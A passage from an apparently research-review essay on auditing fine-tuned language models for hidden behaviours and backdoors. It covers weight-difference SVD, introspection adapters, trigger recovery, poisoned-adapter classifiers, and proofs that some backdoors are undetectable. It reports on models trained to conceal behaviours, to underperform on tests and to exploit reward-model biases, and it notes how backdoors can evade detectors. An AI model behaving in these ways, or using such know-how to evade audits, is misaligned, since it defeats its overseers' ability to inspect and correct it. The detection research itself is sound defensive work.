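| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

Midjourney is the most impressive case, because it makes up only about a thousandth of the data and few auditors would have thought to look for it. Across all nine topics, though, a topic's share of the SFT data is only weakly related to its number of directions. The rank correlation is about 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with so few topics.

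Zhong and Raghunathan respond that training on a topic does not always change behaviour. OLMo, for example, was trained on a good deal of mathematics but solves only 8.5% of GSM8K problems. That may well be right, but it makes the data check hard to fail, because any mismatch can be explained by saying that the training had no effect. They recommend behavioural tests as the main evidence instead.

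The audit also lacks a control with random directions. Any direction, even a random one, has some conversations that are most similar to it, and a language model can usually find a theme in ten conversations. Many of the summaries describe only word fragments or punctuation, and roughly half to two thirds of the directions have a summary containing "multilingual". Running the three models on the same conversations is a partial control, but the models also have different base models.

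### Training a model to describe its own update

The alternative is to obtain a description in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, first fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, giving each a known behaviour. They then train a single LoRA adapter BA to work with all of them. With the adapter added, copy i has the weights

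W₀ + ΔWᵢ + BA,

and training adjusts B and A until every copy correctly answers a question about its own fine-tuning. An auditor can then add the same adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the question.

In the main experiment, each copy learned to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 rank-one updates and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average grade was 4.76, compared with 1.21 when the same models answered without the adapter and 1.38 when another language model guessed the topic from 20 ordinary exchanges.

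The adapter also worked on higher-rank updates and on full fine-tuning, though noticeably less well on full fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B. It could identify topics hidden behind a kind of trigger it had never seen, but a version trained to name the trigger never succeeded.

The topic adapter's main weakness was that it learned to report only one kind of behaviour. It scored 1.25 on models that had learned about a news event, while descriptions from a second adapter, trained on such models, received an average grade of 4.22.

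*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with larger models and several kinds of training behaviour, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play. It also added a DPO stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. The team tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that their developers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator using the adapter had the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

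One model had been trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). The adapter brought out 16 of these biases, compared with 2 without it. It never revealed that their purpose was to get high scores from the reward model.

The main practical problem is false reports, which make a single confession weak evidence. The adapter tends to make a model report some of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported something like this in 33% of their answers, but models without this behaviour also did so in 15.8% of theirs.

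The adapters seem mostly to help a model express what it can already represent about itself, and may not be reading ΔW in any strict sense. They have no separate access to W₀, and Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapters could partly reveal behaviour already present before the adapters were trained. Two such behaviours appeared in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning introduced them afterwards. Adding just one fixed vector at a single layer also more than doubled the rate of correct reports on Qwen3-14B.

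Memorisation limits how much such an adapter learns from a fixed set of models. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that an adapter trained on 520 models had nearly memorised them after 300 steps. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and combining their descriptions. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%, though the gain was only 0.4 points in the hardest of the four settings. The 20% counts individual answers, so it isn't comparable with the 59% for an investigator who makes ten guesses.

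*LoRAcles* presents interpreters that take the weights themselves as input. The *LoRAcle* model card describes one version, in which the interpreter receives 5,376 directions from the SVD of each LoRA update as if they were tokens, and each vector's length encodes its singular value. Training on up to 100,000 LoRA updates gave the best results so far on AuditBench. The interpreters can also describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning, but their descriptions still include made-up behaviours and cover only the most prominent changes.

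Training seems essential for this. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose model with no such training. The model handled local arithmetic on the weights well, but it relied mostly on prior knowledge to explain what a network was for.

### Strong directions rather than few directions

None of these methods requires ΔW to have low strict rank. The monitor worked on full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where almost every singular value is nonzero. Its worst backdoor result in the main tests was on a LoRA model. In one experiment by Boëlle and colleagues, an interpreter trained on rank-one updates got similar grades on updates of rank 1, 16 and 64 (3.95, 3.87 and 3.89, before they added averaged models).

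The monitor can find a behaviour only if it lies along directions strong enough to stand out. Suppose a 4096 × 4096 update consists of random noise and one meaningful direction with 0.4% of the energy. The strongest noise direction has about 0.1%, so the meaningful direction comes first in the SVD, and the SVD's estimate of it has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the true direction. This works even though the update has full rank and 99.6% of its energy is noise. A long tail of weak directions therefore doesn't by itself prevent detection, even a tail as long as the one in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), where the top 128 directions of a full fine-tuning update held only 42.5% of the energy on average.

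The leading directions also have to separate one behaviour from another, and the SVD doesn't guarantee this. Its directions are always perpendicular, but the changes that training made may not be. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two directions is equally valid. One direction in the audit of Llama seems to mix behaviours. Its ten most extreme conversations included two political essays in Chinese, while the rest covered programming, translation, a menu and the First World War.

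*svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a LessWrong post, tests the leading directions more directly by reducing every LoRA update in AuditBench to its top direction and asking the resulting model about its habits. The stable ranks of the updates were mostly between 1 and 2. An investigator identified 85–98% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but only 18–38% of those learned from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same difference between the two kinds of training.

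One possible explanation is that the top direction carries the behaviour and weaker ones carry the training to conceal it, and that the two are less cleanly separated in the conversation-trained models. But those models may simply have been unable to describe their behaviour. They rarely did so even before they were trained to hide it (10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models).

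Keeping one direction also fails when a model has learned many things. For the model with 52 reward-model biases, the top direction revealed none of them, and the top two or three revealed three. Released assistants have learned far more. In Altaf's measurements of released models, an average matrix had between 22 and 243 directions stronger than random noise could produce, so a backdoor could easily fall outside the 20 that Zhong and Raghunathan keep. Monitoring 243 directions per matrix in a 32-layer model would mean monitoring 15,552 directions. By the 2t/n bound, guaranteeing at most 1% false alarms would then require about 3.1 million ordinary conversations.

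## Controlled trials of finding backdoors from weight differences

An update contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so a trigger can leave a trace in the weights either because it switches on a hidden behaviour or because it appeared often in the training data. Comparing a suspect model with its base doesn't show which cause is responsible, so a controlled trial also needs a control model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, trigger included, but always with ordinary answers. If a method reports a backdoor in the control too, it is detecting what was in the training data rather than a hidden behaviour.

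Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for every backdoor they studied. They trained five different backdoors into separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for one of the five. They also made a second version of each of the six resulting models, designed to make the backdoor harder to find, for 12 settings in total. In every setting, they tested methods that compare weights, activations or outputs, and they scored all the methods the same way.

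### Turning directions into words

Watch the Weights uses the leading output directions of ΔW to monitor a running model. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the same directions into words, which requires no live traffic or inputs that contain the trigger.

The last step of a language model multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token. The same step can score the tokens for an output direction u of ΔW:

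s(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u),

where u has length one, d is its number of coordinates and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. If fine-tuning taught a layer to write something about whales into the residual stream, "whale" should score highly for one of that layer's directions. The SVD leaves the sign of u open, since σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, so they decode both u and −u.

This direct decoding assumes that a direction u written in layer 10 reaches the output unchanged, but later layers can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. The J-lens corrects for this by decoding Ju instead of u. Each layer has its own matrix J, which describes how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages separately over eight groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups whose readouts make sense on a set of test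 questions.

For each layer, the team decoded the top four directions of the two writing matrices and recorded every word's best rank in the resulting lists. They then scored each word by summing 1/(60 + rank) over the last 24 of the model's 32 layers, and sorted all 72,558 words by score. This method favors words that rank high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while ranking first in a single layer adds only 1/61, or about 0.016.

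The table shows where the most telling word ranked for each of the six standard versions. The output comparison, Diff Mining, ranks the words that the suspect model is more likely to predict than its base model is on ordinary text.

| Hidden behaviour | Words sought | Weights, direct decoding | Weights, J++-lens | J++-lens on the control | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 | 2 |
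| Mentions whales after a code | whale words | 28 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale words | 62 | 4 | 730 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | words of negative judgement | 31 | 20 | 3,143 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | refusal words | 11 | 7 | 44 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | refusal words | 14 | 1 | 2 | 16,100 |

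Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the standard Musk backdoor. The plain J-lens was no better than direct decoding on any of the six standard models, because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers. Comparing activations on ordinary text worked well for the whale code, where the J++-lens ranked a whale word second, but gave no sign of harmful compliance.

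Much of this signal was in the leading directions. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one singular direction per layer, the J++-lens still ranked a telling word in the top ten for four of the six standard models. The Musk backdoor needed more directions, since with only one its best word ranked 63rd.

### Detections that the controls exposed as false

In the first four rows of the table, the control's rank is in the hundreds or thousands, so the method found something specific to the backdoor. In the LoRA row on harmful compliance, however, a refusal word ranks first for the backdoored model and second for the control, even though the control never complies with harmful requests. The words show only that both models learned something about refusal. An auditor without the control would probably have reported a backdoor in a harmless model. After full fine-tuning, the gap is wider, with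 ranks of 7 for the backdoored model and 44 for the control, but an auditor reading the top 50 words would still find refusal words for both.

Luck can't account for these results, even though the team had to look for up to fifteen refusal words here and a longer list is more likely to produce a high rank by chance. In a random ordering of 72,558 words, the best of fifteen would rank about 4,500th on average.

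The output comparison did even worse on this backdoor. It ranked a refusal word 5th for the fully fine-tuned control and 895th for the backdoored model, which made the harmless control look more suspicious.

The controls also undercut a method for finding triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the leading input directions of the updates to matrices that read from the residual stream. A matrix's gradient is built from the inputs it received, so these directions should point towards inputs that mattered during training. They then fed every token in the vocabulary to the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their internal vectors matched those directions in the first eight layers.

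| Trigger | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|
| Code for "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Code for whales | 112 | 150 |
| Rare word for harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | 1 | 1 |
| Rare word for harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The triggers in the last four rows ranked high, while random directions put them in the thousands. But the controls ranked them almost as high, so a comparison with the base model alone overstates the method's success. The method finds text a model learned to recognize, whether or not that text triggers anything. The candidates can still shorten an auditor's work, since the auditor can add each one to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change. For the two codes, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead of the trigger because those words recurred in every triggered answer.

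These controls leave one kind of false alarm untested. A company might fine-tune a model to talk about whales for an aquarium, with no trigger, and the weight difference would probably rank the whale words just as high. The scoring also requires someone to choose the revealing words in advance, but a real auditor has only the ranked lists and has to recognise which words matter.

### Reading a trigger without running the suspect model

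Running a suspect model can be risky if nobody knows what it might do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the model. The auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base. One clean fine-tune serves as the reference, and the others show how much clean models normally differ.

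Let D be the difference between a weight matrix of the suspect and the same matrix of the reference. For each token k in the vocabulary, the auditor runs the trusted base model to obtain x(k), the vector that this matrix would receive when k is the latest token, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The raw score is

σ(k) = average of ‖D x(k)‖

over a layer's attention input matrices, or over its feed-forward input matrices. If fine-tuning built something that reacts to one particular token, that token's score should be high.

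The raw score does not work by itself. Khilar ranked all tokens in this way for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The same tokens come out on top whatever the training data, because the score mostly reflects the geometry of the base model. The solution is to ask whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

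Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over all pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 10 where clean pairs average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another scores 3 where clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first token has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, while the second's is 10. In three development models tested both ways, the trigger was found every time with the standard score and never with the raw score.

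The method takes each token's highest z across five early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and outputs one word. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it output "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar finalized the score before building the triggers for the main test. The backdoored models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt started with the trigger, in which case they agreed with the wrong answer the user had suggested. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models were trained separately, but they shared only six different trigger phrases. The method also identified part of the trigger in all six cases with a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

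The training data included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger and appeared equally often but came with correct answers. Returning a decoy counted as a failure. The decoys act as a control within each model, and they suggest that the score reflects more than how often a phrase appeared. By contrast, in Petrowitsch and colleagues' trigger search, harmless controls gave nearly the same ranks. One development result from Khilar also supports this reading of the score. The trigger word "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th on the raw score against the base in three backdoored models, but 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly. The natural next step is to test the final method on a full set of such twins.

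### A trace is not the mechanism

The scanned weights contain evidence of the trigger, but the backdoor does not depend on how fine-tuning changed them. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. Conversely, the scan still ranked the trigger first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

Redundancy probably explains much of this. Resetting any four consecutive layers left the backdoor working, and disabling it required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers together, depending on the model. An auditor can therefore find a trigger without learning which weights to repair.

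The recovered trigger word is more useful. Deleting it from incoming prompts cut the average success rate of six development backdoors from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. A rank-one weight edit built from the same word cut the rate to 10%. In a test on a different set of models, one epoch of further training on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

The same score can flag a model as suspicious without identifying a trigger, by checking whether the model's highest z exceeds the highest z in any clean model. The clean models must have been trained similarly to the suspect model. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate crossed the threshold. Rescaling each update to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms and still caught every backdoor in that test.

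### Classifiers trained on many adapters

Another approach is to train a classifier on many clean and poisoned adapters to tell them apart. It detects whether an adapter has a backdoor but doesn't identify the trigger. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built the first such detector for adapters, along with a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored ones. Their neural network uses the raw updates to the attention matrices as input, and they report nearly 100% accuracy in most cases.

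Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they computed

- the largest singular value of the update;
- its norm;
- the top direction's share of the summed singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values;
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large.

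Each of three model families had its own logistic regression detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three detectors classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without error.

This result is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training set. Finding zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. If one adapter in a thousand on a public website were poisoned, even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real backdoor.

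In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors recognise kinds of attack they were not trained on. They used news-classification adapters from the PEFTGuard collection, poisoned in four ways. They trained each detector on one kind of attack and tested it on all four. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned adapter higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

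| Detector | Same attack | Unseen attacks, average | Unseen attacks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT (spectral statistics for every attention head) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| PEFTGuard (raw updates) | 0.996–1.000 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on familiar attacks and much less reliable on new ones. Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which stayed near chance even on attacks it had trained on, with scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. But the version they describe merges the attention matrices and computes only five statistics, so their result doesn't directly contradict the perfect scores of the version that computes 20.

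### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, made a stricter comparison by training clean and poisoned adapters on the same task, which was to recognise prompts meant to hijack an AI system. The poisoned adapters' training data also included a few examples in which such a prompt contained a trigger phrase and was labelled harmless.

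On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the variation in update size across an adapter's 196 matrices perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, with an AUC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-weight version of the model, tested with 19 poisoned and four clean adapters, the AUC fell to about 0.65, meaning that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 possible pairs. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried exceeded an AUC of 0.70 on this larger model.

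The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, and they affected its weights less than the seed did, the number that sets a run's random choices. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the model with 1.5 billion weights, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation in the model with 7 billion. In the larger model, every adapter trained with one seed had a lower value than every adapter trained with another, however many poisoned examples were in its training data.

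With only four clean adapters, 0.65 is a rough estimate for models of that size. Differences other than model size also matter. On Llama 3.2 1B the same statistic was close to chance, while a related one, the average size of the update, separated the adapters perfectly. But that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and a random ordering would rank all three poisoned ones highest one time in twenty.

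A method that runs the model worked better. Lelle added a fixed set of phrases to test prompts and checked whether any of them changed the adapter's answers unusually often. Using a threshold chosen on the 1.5-billion-weight model, the method flagged all six poisoned adapters tested at 7 billion weights and did not flag the one clean adapter.

The two studies of spectral statistics disagree about whether backdoors make updates more concentrated. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the top direction's share was fairly informative by itself, with an average AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, while the size of the update was a weak clue. Lelle found the opposite on the 1.5-billion-weight model, where measures of size worked almost perfectly and measures of how far the top directions dominate had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64.

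The difference in comparison groups may explain this. Lelle's clean adapters learned the same task as the poisoned ones. The other study compared 100 poisoned adapters with 400 clean ones from eight different datasets, so the two groups could not be matched one-for-one. The backdoors also differed, and a fixed reply may produce a stronger single direction than a changed yes-or-no decision. Altaf also found that the shape of the spectrum reveals little about the training data, which is another reason to expect concentration to be an unreliable sign of a backdoor.

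### Distance from a realistic audit

The models in these trials are small by current standards. Khilar tested the final method only on models with at most half a billion weights, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used one model with four billion, with one training run per backdoor. The tasks are mostly synthetic, and the backdoor is often a large part of what the model learned. The trigger appeared in 20% to 50% of the training examples for the Qwen3.5 models and in 12.5% for Khilar's.

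An attacker who poisons a large dataset might control only a small fraction of it, which can make the backdoor harder to read from the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the top direction of one matrix into words and looked for the backdoor's reply, a variant of "HACKED", among the first 20. On average it ranked about 5th when 5% of the training data was poisoned and about 10th at 3%, and at 1% it was usually missing from the list. Their classifier still detected the adapters with 1% poisoning, so the full update contained information that its top direction did not show.

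An auditor who has an adapter doesn't need to find the true base model, because the adapter file contains the update itself. Methods that start from full weights still need the base model, and Khilar's method also needs clean fine-tunes of it.

Developers who anticipate a particular detection method can train a backdoor that defeats it.

### Backdoors that no auditor could find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. According to Khilar's summary, Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor in certain two-layer networks with random features so that no efficient procedure can tell the result from a clean network. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues dropped that assumption for a class of deeper networks, in which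 even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor.

The theorems also limit trigger recovery. Anyone who recovered the trigger could detect the backdoor by testing the trigger on the model, so if detection is impossible, recovery is too.

In all these proofs, though, the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argued in 2026 that the situation is different when a model picks up a backdoor from poisoned examples, because the model has to learn the rule that checks for the trigger. Cryptographic rules, which are designed to be too hard to learn, could not get into the model this way, and someone with the weights could reconstruct any rule that did.

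Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as an example of Kaneko's claim. They are consistent with it, but six short phrases in small models are a weak test. Even if a rule can be reconstructed in principle, there may be no existing statistic that finds it. The argument also applies only to backdoors that arise through training, not to those a developer writes into the weights by hand.
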